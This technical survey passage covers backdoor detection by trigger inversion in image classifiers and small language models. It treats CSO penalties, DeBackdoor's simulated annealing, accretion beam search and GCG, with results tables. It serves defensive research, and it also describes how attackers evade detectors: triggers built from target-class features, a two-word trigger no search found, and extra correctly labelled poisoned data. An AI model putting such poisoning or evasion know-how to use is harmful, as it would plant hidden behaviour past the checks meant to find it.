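Like praise words, some image patterns score high without being the trigger. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) searched for triggers in networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. For patch triggers, their method separated clean from backdoored networks perfectly on three of the four image sets. On the fourth, MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the area under the ROC curve was 0.9. The method identified the correct target class for 94.4% of the backdoored MNIST networks, and its wrong answers were all the digit 8.

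Popovic and colleagues explain that it is easy to give other digits the features of an 8. A 3, for instance, needs only a few extra strokes. They call this a natural backdoor, meaning a small pattern that sends many inputs to one class although nobody planted it. On three of the four image sets, the triggers found in clean networks favoured one particular class.

If the permitted trigger is large enough, almost any classifier seems to have a backdoor. The competition allowed patches of up to 10×10 pixels, and an MNIST image is only 28×28. In clean networks, the search mostly found patches in the centre of the image, where they could redraw the digit.

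A defender cannot rule out a natural backdoor just because the recovered pattern looks nothing like the target class. *Model Orthogonalization*, by Tao, Liu and colleagues, defines the distance between two classes as the difficulty of flipping all or most examples of one class to the other. In many publicly available networks these distances are very small, and "turtle" can be closer to "bird" than "cat" is to "dog".

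Researchers disagree about whether such a pattern is a false alarm. Popovic and colleagues regard any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. Li and colleagues want to exclude words that favour a class for ordinary reasons, because those words are not evidence of tampering. Both views are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Someone worried about an outsider fooling a traffic-sign classifier should care about any small patch that works, while someone deciding whether to trust a supplier needs evidence of a planted trigger. CSO is designed to find that evidence, so a network that passes a CSO test may still be easy to fool.

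### The penalty in image detectors

Yang and colleagues presented the image version of CSO at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They motivate it with a linear classifier whose logit for class k is w_k · y. They assume that the weights of an ordinary class are a weighted sum of its own training examples, while the weights of the target class also include a poisoned example. If the search for each class is restricted to inputs of length 1 that are perpendicular to all of that class's clean examples, the logit of every ordinary class is exactly zero. The part of the poisoned example that is perpendicular to the target class's clean examples still contributes to that class's logit, so its largest value is above zero.

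Yang and colleagues say that the assumption holds for multi-class support vector machines and perceptrons, two standard linear methods. But the usual versions also subtract examples of other classes from a class's weights, so ordinary classes would not fall to exactly zero. For deep networks, the argument motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that it will work.

They use ten clean images per class and the activations of the network's last convolutional layer. For each class they learn a mask that keeps the activations the network needs to recognise that class. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's activations and the masked activations of the clean images, with negative similarities counted as zero. The text version compares changes instead, which would be impossible for MM-BD because its search has no original image from which to measure a change.

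They added the penalty to MM-BD, Neural Cleanse and the detector by Xiang and colleagues. The table lists detection rates on CIFAR-10 for attacks with one source class, first without the penalty and then with it. Each rate comes from ten networks, with five runs per network.

| Attack | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 66% → 96% | 94% → 90% | 10% → 12% |
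| Chessboard | 32% → 78% | 70% → 82% | 100% → 100% |
| One pixel | 68% → 100% | 78% → 96% | 100% → 100% |
| Blended patch | 52% → 84% | 60% → 76% | 90% → 98% |
| Image warping | 0% → 20% | 0% → 14% | 10% → 10% |
| Reduced colour depth | 0% → 36% | 0% → 8% | 0% → 12% |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 14% → 4% | 28% → 30% | 38% → 28% |

MM-BD gains the most. Its false alarm rate fell from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet, as one would expect if intrinsic features had caused many of the earlier alarms. The detector by Xiang and colleagues still misses most noise patches, since the penalty does not change the kind of trigger the detector assumes. Warping and reduced colour depth remain hard for all three detectors at these low poisoning rates.

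The gains hold over a range of settings. With the noise patch, MM-BD's detection rate stayed between 90% and 96% for λ from 200 to 800 but fell to 70% at λ = 100. Five clean images per class worked about as well as ten, though the false alarm rate rose to 30% with a single image.

Yang and colleagues also made the backdoor more selective. They added the trigger to some images from classes outside the attack and kept their correct labels, so that the network learned to respond to the trigger only in images from the source class. The penalty raised MM-BD's detection rate on this attack from 40% to 70% for the noise patch and from 0% to 66% for the chessboard. An attacker can lower the rate again by adding more of the correctly labelled images. Raising their share of the training set from 0.1% to 0.3% reduced detection of the noise patch from 70% to 46%, and the attack still succeeded 89% of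 the time.

CSO can also steer a search away from the activations of every known class at once. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, 2026) uses it this way to look for inputs that a network still confidently assigns to one of those classes.

### Triggers made from the target class's own features

An attacker who knows about the penalty can build the trigger from the features it suppresses. Yang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with "dog" as the target class. For each poisoned image, they cut a different 8×8 piece from a 16×16-pixel picture of a dog's face and blended it in, at strengths from 0.2 to 0.8. At the highest strength, the poisoned images were almost as similar to genuine dog images in their masked activations (0.64) as the dog images were to one another (0.67). MM-BD with the penalty still detected the backdoor in 90% of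 runs, and in all of them at strengths up to 0.5.

The text version performed less well. Li and colleagues poisoned ten Qwen3-0.6B models with the trigger "magnificent" and ten with "fabulous magnificent". The attacks had an average success rate of 100%, with clean accuracy above 90%. The discrete search found the "magnificent" backdoor in all ten models, and a faster version that searches over embeddings found it in eight. Neither search detected "fabulous magnificent" in any model. Li and colleagues do not explain why adding one word prevented detection.

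Li and colleagues reply that the stronger attack is no longer stealthy. They added 20 other words of praise, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", to reviews in place of the trigger. In models with the "fabulous magnificent" backdoor, these words had a median attack success rate of 42% and a maximum of 73%. In models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor, the figures were 13% and 34%. Ordinary users might set off the "fabulous magnificent" backdoor by accident, because many other words of praise also activate it. Li and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that removes words which make a text less predictable. It removed both trigger words from the poisoned reviews and reduced accuracy on clean reviews by 4%.

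The reply is fair for this trigger, but relying on ONION means checking every input after deployment, whereas CSO is meant to certify a model before anyone uses it. The defender could try the 20 praise words before deployment, but without a clean model to compare against, there is no obvious way to tell whether a median of 42% is unusual. ONION also misses "Tell me seriously", so a defender would need both methods. Even together, they might miss a phrase such as "I wanted to love it", which contains a word of praise but reads naturally in a negative review. Li and colleagues did not test a trigger of that kind.

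## Greedy search and gradient-guided token replacement

A penalty can give the trigger the best score of all permitted inputs, but the search still has to find it. The simplest method is hill climbing. It starts from some input, scores the inputs that differ from it in one place, and moves to a better one. It repeats this until no single change improves the score.

Steepest ascent always makes the best single change. In the original five-bit example, it reaches 11111 from the 16 starts with at least two trigger bits on. From the other 16, it reaches 11000, because a lone trigger bit lowers the margin and the search switches it off.

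A version that needs less computation tests changes in random order and accepts the first one that helps. When two trigger bits are on, two of the changes it would accept switch one of them off and only one completes the trigger, so the search completes it only a third of the time. Averaged over all 32 starts, it succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% for steepest ascent. However, steepest ascent has to score every neighbour. The five-bit string has five neighbours, but a three-token trigger from a 58,000-token vocabulary has about 174,000.

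### Building a trigger one token at a time

Hill climbing on text changes a candidate of fixed length, while accretion starts with single tokens and adds one token at a time. Accretion usually keeps several partial candidates at each length, which is called beam search, so that one misleading first choice does not ruin the result.

Li and colleagues described an accretion algorithm in 2025 and refined it in 2026. For each class, it works as follows:

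1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger and keep the N best. Both papers use N = 20.
2. Combine each sequence in this pool with every token in the vocabulary, and try the tokens in all orders.
3. Keep the N best of the new sequences and return to step 2.

In the film-review models, the search usually finds "seriously" first, then has to insert "Tell" in front of it and "me" between the two. A beam search that only appends tokens could never get from "seriously" to "Tell me seriously".

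The 2025 version always stops at three tokens. If the trigger is longer, the search may recover only part of it, though Li and colleagues say that a part may be enough to detect the backdoor. The 2026 version does not need a fixed length. It compares the best penalised score at the new length, J_new, with the best at the previous length, J_old. Lower scores are better, and the search stops and discards the last token when

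(J_old − J_new) / J_new < 0.05

Taken literally, this rule fails when J_new is negative. If the score improves from 2 to −1, the left side is −3, so the search would discard the token that improved it. A complete trigger can easily have a negative score, since its margin term is close to −1 and its similarity to the target class is around zero. The program presumably divides by the absolute value, because Li and colleagues recovered complete three-token triggers with it.

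### The first token rankings

The 2025 experiments used ten Flan-T5-small film-review models, five clean and five poisoned with "Tell me seriously." In three of the poisoned models, Li and colleagues added the phrase to negative reviews and relabelled them as positive (dirty-label poisoning). In the other two, they added it to positive reviews without changing the labels (clean-label poisoning). The clean-label method needs more poisoned examples because the label is already correct, so the model depends less on the phrase to predict it.

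The table lists the ranks of the trigger's parts under the penalised score. Li and colleagues published the rankings of pairs for three models and of triples for two.

| Poisoning | "seriously" | "Tell seriously" | "Tell me seriously" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 0.5% | 5th | 8th | 2nd |
| Dirty-label, 0.8% | 2nd | 5th | not published |
| Dirty-label, 1% | 5th | not published | not published |
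| Clean-label, 5% | 4th | not published | 1st |
| Clean-label, 7% | 2nd | 1st | not published |

All the published ranks are well inside the pool of 20. Keeping only the best token would have lost "seriously" in every model. In the model with 0.5% dirty-label poisoning, the pool was also needed at the second step because seven other pairs, such as "Overall blast", ranked above "Tell seriously". The top final candidate in this model was "Overall some treat", so a defender who looked only at the first result would have missed the trigger.

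In the model with 5% clean-label poisoning, "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" ranked second and third. The model seems to have learned a looser pattern than the exact phrase, which helps the search because several nearby phrases also score well.

To detect the backdoor, Li and colleagues averaged the margin and the share of misclassified reviews over the five best candidates for each class. The two averages separated the five real backdoors, in the positive class of the poisoned models, from the 15 other cases, which were the negative class of those models and both classes of the clean ones. This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues tested only five poisoned models with a single trigger and did not set a threshold in advance.

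### What accretion costs

Let T be the time needed to score every token in the vocabulary once, which we can call a scan. The first step takes one scan per class. To reach length j, the search combines each of the N sequences in the pool with every token, and the new token can go into any of j places. This takes N × j scans. For K classes and triggers of up to m tokens, the total is

K × (T + N × T × (2 + 3 + … + m))

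This is the formula that Li and colleagues give in 2026. With two classes, a pool of 20 and a maximum length of three, it comes to

2 × (1 + 20 × (2 + 3)) = 202 scans

With 58,000 tokens, 202 scans cover about 11.7 million candidates, compared with 195 trillion possible three-token triggers for each class. The search must test each candidate on the clean reviews of the other class, which takes about 586 million runs of the model for 50 reviews.

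The real number of scans could be higher than 202. The published formula assumes that the existing tokens keep their order when a new one is added, but the algorithm tries all orders. A three-token sequence has six orders, not the three that the formula counts, which would raise the total to 322. The stopping rule also adds a round, because the search has to try four tokens to learn that a fourth does not help. Under the published formula, this round raises the total from 202 to 362.

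Li and colleagues report a running time of 1,400 minutes for Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smaller models they tested. If the search used 202 scans, each took about seven minutes.

Pool size has the greatest effect on compute. With the penalty, a pool of 20 is ample. Ranked by margin alone, "seriously" came 830th, so a search without the penalty would need a pool of at least 830 to keep it. That would take 8,302 scans, about 41 times as many as with a pool of 20, or about 40 days at seven minutes per scan. Accretion's success therefore depends at least as much on the score as on the search procedure.

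### Triggers whose parts score badly

Accretion can find a trigger only if at least one of its tokens ranks in the top N alone, some pair containing that token ranks in the top N pairs, and so on up to the complete trigger. The remaining tokens can score badly by themselves. For example, "Tell" and "me" may have little effect alone, but the search also tests them next to "seriously", where their effect is visible.

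The five-bit example has no such chain. Suppose the search starts with all bits off, switches on one bit at a time, and stops when the best margin no longer rises. Each natural bit alone has a margin of 1, and each trigger bit alone has −1. Among the ten pairs, 11000 has a margin of 2, the six mixed pairs have 0, and the three pairs of trigger bits have −2. With a pool of seven, the search drops all the trigger pairs and stops at 11000. It needs to keep at least eight of the ten pairs to reach 00111 at the next step.

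Suppose a three-token trigger comes from a 58,000-token vocabulary, and each of its tokens alone has no more effect than a random word. The probability that at least one of them enters a pool of 20 is about 60 in 58,000, or roughly 1 in 970. Even then, a pair of trigger tokens would have to enter the pool by similar luck.

Starting with all pairs instead of single tokens would avoid the first bottleneck, but it would take 58,000 scans per class, or about nine months at seven minutes per scan. It would also fail if pairs had no effect, as in the five-bit example.

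An attacker could try to create such a trigger by adding correctly labelled training reviews that contain only part of the phrase. The model would then learn to ignore "seriously" on its own. Yang and colleagues used correctly labelled examples in a similar way on images.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy methods have a performance guarantee for some problems. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) studied when this guarantee applies to text. In their problem, the searcher may replace up to m words in a document, each with one of a few alternatives, to raise the score of a target class. They prove that finding the best replacements is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm can solve every case efficiently.

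Let f(S) be the highest score that the searcher can reach by changing only the words at the positions in S. Adding a position to S can never lower f, because the searcher may leave that word alone. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns. For every set X contained in a larger set Y, and every position i outside Y, this means

f(X with i added) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with i added) − f(Y)

A position then contributes at least as much when added early as when added late. This is what makes greedy search work. Suppose the best m positions together would raise the score by G, and greedy search is still R short of that result. Adding all the best positions to the current set would close the gap, so by diminishing returns at least one of them, added alone, closes R/m of it. Greedy search picks a position that is at least as good. Each step therefore reduces the gap to at most (1 − 1/m) of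 its previous size, and after m steps it is at most

(1 − 1/m)^m × G

For three positions this is about 0.30 × G, so greedy search achieves at least 70% of the possible gain. For any number of positions, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

A conjunctive trigger, which works only when all its parts are present, has increasing returns instead. Starting from 11000 in the five-bit example, allowing the search to change one or two trigger bits leaves the best possible margin at 2, but allowing it to change three raises that margin to 5. If f were submodular, greedy search would gain at least 2.1, but a search that stops when no single change raises the margin gains nothing here.

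Lei and colleagues state that f is submodular for two types of simplified network. One is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and keeps a running summary of what it has read, in this case a single number. The summary must have a positive weight in both the next step and the final score, and the function that updates it must be non-decreasing and concave, which means that its slope never increases. Concavity rules out a conjunctive trigger because equal increases in the function's input raise the summary less and less. It also rules out max(0, ·), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1.

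The other is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of neighbouring words. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response and computes a sum of these responses with fixed weights. Lei and colleagues assume that the windows do not overlap, that the weights are not negative, and that every permitted replacement increases every filter's response.

These assumptions are not enough. Take the trigger term from the five-bit example by itself:

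6·max(0, x3 + x4 + x5 − 2)

A single filter with a three-word window can compute this and meets all the stated conditions. But changing one or two of the words adds nothing, while changing all three adds 6, so f is not submodular. The result does hold if each window contains only one word and each word has only one possible replacement, because a filter then cannot respond to a combination of words.

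Lei and colleagues experimented with less restricted networks. Their convolutional network read three words at a time, and their recurrent network had 512 hidden units. Greedy search is not guaranteed to reach 63% on either network, though it may still work well in practice.

Universal triggers in clean models seem to have diminishing returns. In experiments by Wallace and colleagues, adding one word reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, and adding ten reduced it to 13%, so the first word lowered accuracy more than the next nine combined. A planted trigger need not follow this pattern, because the attacker chooses which combinations appear in the poisoned examples.

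### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Each accretion scan is slow because it scores every token exactly. Gradient-guided methods first estimate the effect of each swap linearly as (e_new − e_old) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, then exactly score only the swaps with the best estimates. The current token's embedding, e_old, is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the ranking depends only on e_new · ∇L. Multiplying the embedding table by the gradient once therefore ranks the whole vocabulary for that position.

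Ebrahimi and colleagues combine this estimate with beam search to change several characters in a text. According to *White-to-Black* (2019), each step keeps the K sequences of changes that increase the loss most.

Wallace and colleagues adapted it to universal triggers. Their search begins with a neutral sequence such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and selects the 20 or so tokens with the lowest estimated loss at each position. It then goes through the positions from left to right, runs the model with each of these candidates in place, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

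Wallace and colleagues got much better results when they computed the exact loss for more candidate tokens. Keeping several sequences in a beam helped little or not at all for classification, but considerably in attacks on question-answering models. Random restarts ended with similar losses, which they take as a sign that many effective triggers exist. This makes their task easier than that of a defender trying to recover a planted trigger, who needs a particular sequence rather than any that works.

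Swapping tokens can also produce an infeasible input, because after the search replaces part of a word, the model may split the resulting text into different tokens than the search chose. Wallace and colleagues therefore convert the trigger back to text after each replacement and tokenize it again. This rarely caused problems with triggers of three to six tokens.

### A swap that the gradient misranks

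In an invented example, the search can change only one token, and each token has an embedding of two numbers, a and b. The logit margin of the target class is

2a − 4·max(0, a − 1) + 4·max(0, b − 1)

The current token is at (0, 0), where the margin is 0. Both max terms are flat at this point, so the gradient is (2, 0). The search considers three replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in margin | Actual change in margin |
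|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | +6 | −2 |
| B | (1, 0) | +2 | +2 |
| C | (−0.5, 2) | −1 | +3 |

The estimate reverses the tokens' true order. It overrates A because the margin rises at first but falls once a exceeds 1. It underrates C because b has no effect until it exceeds 1.

Exact scoring corrects only one of these errors. If the search shortlists the two tokens with the best estimates and runs the model on both, it rejects A and chooses B, but it never tests C, the best of the three.

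The last part of a conjunctive trigger can look like C. At 11110 in the five-bit example, switching on the fifth bit would raise the margin by 5. But the trigger term is at its corner, where standard software sets the slope to zero, so the estimated change is −1. A search that relied only on these estimates would reach 11111 only from the four of 32 starts that already contain the complete trigger. Steepest ascent with exact scores reaches it from 16.

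Lei and colleagues also attribute the weak results of earlier gradient methods to non-smooth functions such as max(0, ·) and to the fact that the embeddings of synonyms may not be close together. Their method uses the gradient only to choose which words to change. It selects the five words with the largest gradients, then exactly evaluates every combination of their permitted replacements. With 15 replacements for each word, there could be about a million combinations, so the method needs a short list of replacements and would not work with a full vocabulary.

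With up to 20% of the words replaced, this method fooled a convolutional network in 45% to 56% of cases on three text datasets. Choosing replacements by the linear estimate alone succeeded in 3% to 13% of cases, and exact greedy search, which replaces one word at a time, succeeded in 25% to 45%. The advantage over exact greedy search may be partly specific to this network, which randomly switched off 5% of its units during testing. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise can hide the effect of a single-word change.

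### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a gradient shortlist with random sampling. Although best known from attacks on chatbots, it is a general optimiser for token sequences. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
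3. Sample B swaps from these shortlists at random.
4. Run the model on all B sequences and make the swap with the lowest actual loss.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) uses GCG, with k set to 256 and B to 512, to find text that makes a model begin its reviews with a hidden watermark. For a three-token trigger, these settings give 768 shortlisted swaps, and each step tests at most two-thirds of them. Testing every possible swap from a 58,000-token vocabulary would take about 340 times as many model runs. For a 20-token sequence, the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, so each step tests at most a tenth of them.

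The gradient can be fairly rough because it only produces the shortlist, and the actual loss decides which swap to make. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient from the model's forward-pass activations. But as the example with token C shows, exact scoring cannot recover a good token that never reaches the shortlist.

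GCG also differs from hill climbing in that it can leave a local maximum, because the version above makes the best sampled swap even if the current sequence is better. This rarely helps with a conjunctive trigger. At 11000 in the five-bit example, every one-bit change lowers the margin from 2 to 1. If GCG then tests all five changes, the best one leads back to 11000. It can get further only if its random sample omits that change.

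A defender could search for a backdoor by using GCG to minimise Li and colleagues' penalised score, which has a gradient with respect to the token embeddings. With 50 clean reviews and 512 swaps, one step would take 25,600 forward runs, compared with 2.9 million for a single accretion scan. Li and colleagues did not test this combination. Its success would depend on how often the gradient-based shortlist includes the right tokens.

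### How reliable the gradient is

The most direct measurement comes from an interpretability paper. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searched for short texts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to correspond to one recognisable pattern, such as a particular word or topic. The search resembles trigger inversion because some features respond only to a very specific input.

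One experiment revisited the sequences that GCG had passed through while optimising each of 50 features. From these sequences, it generated 64 new swaps using the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates, and another 64 using tokens to which the language model assigned high probability at the position being changed. It then tested which swaps increased the activation.

The improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 tokens, whereas accurate estimates would have placed most of them at the top of the gradient ranking. The ranking was still useful because the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Many tokens to which the language model assigned high probability improved the activation despite a mediocre gradient rank. Some of these came from the very bottom of the ranking and were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

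A larger shortlist would include more of these overlooked tokens, but the search would test a smaller share of them unless B also increased. Cardoso and colleagues instead alternate between the two sources of swaps and start from sequences found by beam search. Their method produced a stronger activation than GCG for 70% of 486 features. Because the method differs from GCG in several ways, this figure does not measure how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the gradient's errors.

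Another approach is to make the search prefer natural text, since an inconspicuous trigger should be reasonably fluent. Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to GCG and found that stronger penalties produced weaker activations. The penalty therefore did not help the search avoid local maxima, at least for these features.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) fed random sequences of one to ten tokens into a small language model and tried to recover each sequence from the model's next-token logits, so the correct answer was known. GCG put 29.1% of tokens in the correct positions but recovered only 11.8% of sequences completely, as one would expect if the search often gets part of the input right and then gets stuck. A search over relaxed inputs recovered 79.5% of the sequences. Skapars and colleagues suggest that gradients are more informative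 when the search can also compute them at points between actual tokens.

That task gives the search unusually precise feedback, because the correct input reproduces all the logits. When Skapars and colleagues supplied only 25 tokens of output text, GCG recovered 1.7% of the sequences and the relaxed search recovered 3.6%. A defender looking for a backdoor has no known output to match exactly, so neither set of results can be used directly as a success rate for trigger inversion.

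GCG's results also vary from run to run because it samples swaps at random, so runs from the same starting sequence can end at different local maxima. Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from the same starting sequence for each of 50 mostly difficult features. The typical gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. In 62% of cases, starting from text that the language model had generated gave a better result than starting from random tokens.

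## Simulated annealing

GCG can leave a local maximum, but only if its random sample omits the swap that leads straight back. Simulated annealing accepts worse candidates on purpose, often at first and rarely towards the end. To maximise a score, it repeats four steps:

1. Propose a random neighbour of the current input, for example by changing one token.
2. If the neighbour scores at least as well, move to it.
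3. If the neighbour scores lower by Δ, move to it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a positive number, the temperature.
4. Lower T slightly.

At a high temperature T, the search accepts almost every change and wanders at random. As T approaches zero, it becomes hill climbing that tests changes in random order and takes the first one that helps. The name refers to cooling a solid slowly so that it settles into a low-energy state.

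In the five-bit example, the natural optimum 11000 has a margin of 2, and the direct path to 11111 runs through margins of 1 and 0 before reaching 5. If the search proposes one of the five bits at random, the chance of picking a trigger bit that is still off is 3/5, then 2/5, then 1/5. The search accepts each of the two losses with probability exp(−1/T), so the probability of completing the path in three steps is

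(3/5) × (2/5) × (1/5) × exp(−2/T) = 0.048 × exp(−2/T)

This is about 0.0065 at T = 1 and 0.000016 at T = 0.25. The search can make repeated attempts, but from 11000 it needs an average of about 48 proposals to complete the trigger at T = 1 and about 8,000 at T = 0.25, while checking every input takes only 32 evaluations. But a search at a low temperature is more likely to stay at a good input once it finds one. In the long run, the search spends just under half its time at 11111 at T = 1 and 96% at T = 0.25. Annealing therefore starts at a high temperature and then lowers it.

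A high temperature lets the search accept swaps that lower the score, but it doesn't reduce the number of swaps to choose from. For a three-token trigger with a landscape of the same shape and a 58,000-token vocabulary, there are about 174,000 possible swaps at each step. The chance of making the right three in a row is about 1 in 880 trillion, even if the search accepts every swap.

### The link to Metropolis–Hastings sampling

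Annealing is a modified form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing random inputs x in proportion to a chosen weight π(x). From x, the sampler proposes x′ with probability g(x′ | x) and accepts it with probability

min(1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / (π(x) g(x′ | x)))

If a move from x to x′ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse move, the g terms cancel. With π(x) proportional to exp(score/T), a move that lowers the score by Δ is then accepted with probability exp(−Δ/T), which is the annealing rule. An annealing search at a fixed temperature is therefore a Metropolis–Hastings sampler that samples high-scoring inputs more often.

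Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain in their review *Simulated Annealing* that such a sampler almost always ends up at a global optimum if the temperature T is very small, but it can take far too long to settle. Gradual cooling is meant to shorten this time. However, they found no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature rather than keeping it constant.

### How DeBackdoor describes a trigger

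The main use of annealing in trigger inversion is DeBackdoor, which Popovic and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The defender has a few clean images and can see the network's output probabilities, but not its weights. DeBackdoor doesn't search over complete images. The defender chooses a template, a general description of how a trigger might change an image, and the search adjusts the template's parameters:

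- For a patch, it adjusts the location, size, shape and pixel values.
- For a blended trigger, it adjusts a pattern that covers the whole image and the strength of the blending at each pixel.
- For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, it adjusts a small grid of numbers that controls the warping. It tries grids from 3×3 to 6×6, with two numbers per grid point, so it has to set between 18 and 72 numbers.
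- For LIRA, an attack that trains a second network to generate faint noise for each image, it looks for one fixed noise pattern that works on all images.

Each template needs its own rule for proposing neighbours. For a patch, a neighbour has one changed pixel value, a different location or a slightly different shape.

The template for LIRA only approximates the real attack, whose noise varies from image to image. Popovic and colleagues found that networks trained to respond to such varying triggers also respond to some fixed patterns that nobody planted deliberately. DeBackdoor detects the attack through these patterns.

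### Why a plain success rate is a poor guide

Attack success rate, the obvious score for a candidate trigger, changes only when an image's predicted label changes. An adjustment can raise the target class's average probability margin from −0.9 to −0.2 without changing any predicted label, leaving the success rate at zero.

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, prove a worst-case bound on trigger search in an artificial setting. They constructed families of H classifiers in which each classifier has exactly one working trigger, which works on no other member. A defender knows the family but not which member it has received. If each query reveals only whether the target class appears, the defender needs H − 1 queries in the worst case, because a failed candidate rules out only one classifier. This bound applies to every search method, including annealing. With 48 classifiers,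 it is 47 queries. If the defender also sees which other class appears, five queries are enough for one of the families and 15 for another. Hwang and Seok reproduced the figures of five and 15 with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

DeBackdoor needs probabilities because it replaces the success rate with a smoothed version, cASR. Let δ(x) be the probability margin of the target class on image x after adding the trigger. Over b clean images,

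cASR = average over x of 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × δ(x)))

The number λ controls the smoothing. With a very large λ, each image counts as almost exactly 0 or 1, so cASR nearly equals the ordinary success rate. At λ = 10, improving an image's margin from −0.9 to −0.2 raises its contribution from 0.0001 to 0.12, so the improvement can guide the search before the label changes.

The published value of λ is inconsistent with the published scores. Popovic and colleagues report that λ = 0.6 works best and that larger values make detection worse. But probability margins lie between −1 and 1, so with λ = 0.6 the formula can only give values from 35.4% to 64.6%, and they report average scores from 10.2% to 99.9%. An average of 99.9% would require λ to be at least 6.9, even if every image had the largest possible margin. The experiments must have used a different scale for either the margins or λ. The scale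 also affects how the search ranks candidates. At λ = 0.6 the formula is almost a straight line, so the ranking would be much like that given by the average probability margin, which Li and colleagues use for text.

### Cooling, target classes and the threshold

DeBackdoor runs for s steps and sets the temperature at step k to

T = ε × (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

where ε determines how quickly T falls. With s = 10,000 and an illustrative ε of 100, the temperature is 0.98 at the first step, 0.49 at step 100, 0.081 at step 1,000 and 0.0097 at step 5,000. Under the standard acceptance rule, the probability of accepting a loss of 0.05 would be 90% at step 100, 54% at step 1,000 and 0.6% at step 5,000. At the final step T is exactly zero.

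A trigger for one class is usually ineffective for others, so DeBackdoor runs a separate search for each possible target class. Some attacks send each class to a different target. To find these, DeBackdoor tests candidate triggers on images from a single source class and takes the best score over all pairs of source and target. A classifier for 43 traffic signs has 1,806 pairs, and searching them one after another could take over seven hours at 15 seconds each, but the searches can run in parallel.

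DeBackdoor reports a backdoor if the best trigger has a cASR above 95%, a threshold chosen because most attacks aim for a success rate above that level. Unlike MM-BD, this test doesn't need one class to stand out from the rest, so it still works when every class is a target.

### Results on planted image triggers

Popovic and colleagues first tested DeBackdoor on the Trojan Detection Challenge. Its networks include small convolutional networks for MNIST, larger ones for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and vision transformers for traffic signs. For blended triggers, DeBackdoor's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 1.0 on all four image sets. For patch triggers, it was 0.9 on MNIST and 1.0 on the other three. DeBackdoor also scored higher than all 39 entries in the competition. The best entry had learned to recognise backdoors from the weights of 1,000 example networks, which DeBackdoor does not need.

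The recovered patches mostly look nothing like the planted ones. Popovic and colleagues measured how similar the two textures were on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.84 on MNIST but only 0.02 to 0.04 on the other three datasets, not far above the average of about 0.01 for random textures. The recovered patches still usually had higher success rates than the planted ones. So planting one trigger in these networks creates many others that work, and the search only has to find one of them.

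The AUROC was 1.0 in all 12 experiments on WaNet and LIRA. These tested each attack on three image sets, with either one target class or a different target for each source class. The table lists the average cASR of the best triggers.

| Networks | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, searched for warps | 28.8% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| WaNet, one target class | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
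| WaNet, a different target for each class | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Clean, searched for noise | 15.8% | 10.2% | 16.0% |
| LIRA, one target class | 75.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| LIRA, a different target for each class | 67.8% | 59.3% | 97.5% |

WaNet is easy to detect at the 95% threshold, but four of the six LIRA averages fall below it. The AUROC is still perfect because clean networks score much lower. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a template only approximates the attack, but in their scenario the defender has a single network and no clean ones to compare it with. A defender who gets a score of 60% has no obvious way of knowing that clean networks would score about 10%. For LIRA, the perfect AUROC therefore overstates how well the test would work in practice.

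Popovic and colleagues also trained new networks using the code of an earlier study. The triggers were patches, blended patterns and filters that change the colours of the whole image. When the trigger worked on images of every class, DeBackdoor detected between 90% and 100% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean networks. Backdoors that worked on only one class were harder to detect on traffic signs, where DeBackdoor found 76% of those with blended triggers and 74% of those with filters. FreeEagle, a detector with access to the network's weights, found 84% of the same filter backdoors. On 20 classes from ImageNet, DeBackdoor detected every backdoor with no false alarms, including those that made the network misclassify a ram only when it stood in a green meadow. FreeEagle detected 62% of the meadow backdoors.

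### How much of the result is due to annealing

Popovic and colleagues say that hill climbing often gets stuck and that annealing is one reason DeBackdoor outperforms AEVA and B3D, two other black-box detectors. That comparison does not isolate the effect of annealing, because AEVA and B3D also use different scores and have no template for warping. Popovic and colleagues compare annealing directly with hill climbing only in a graph of AUROC against the number of steps. They deliberately used too few images per step in this experiment, since every method might otherwise have reached an AUROC of 1.0. The result supports annealing on this task, but the advantage may be small under normal settings.

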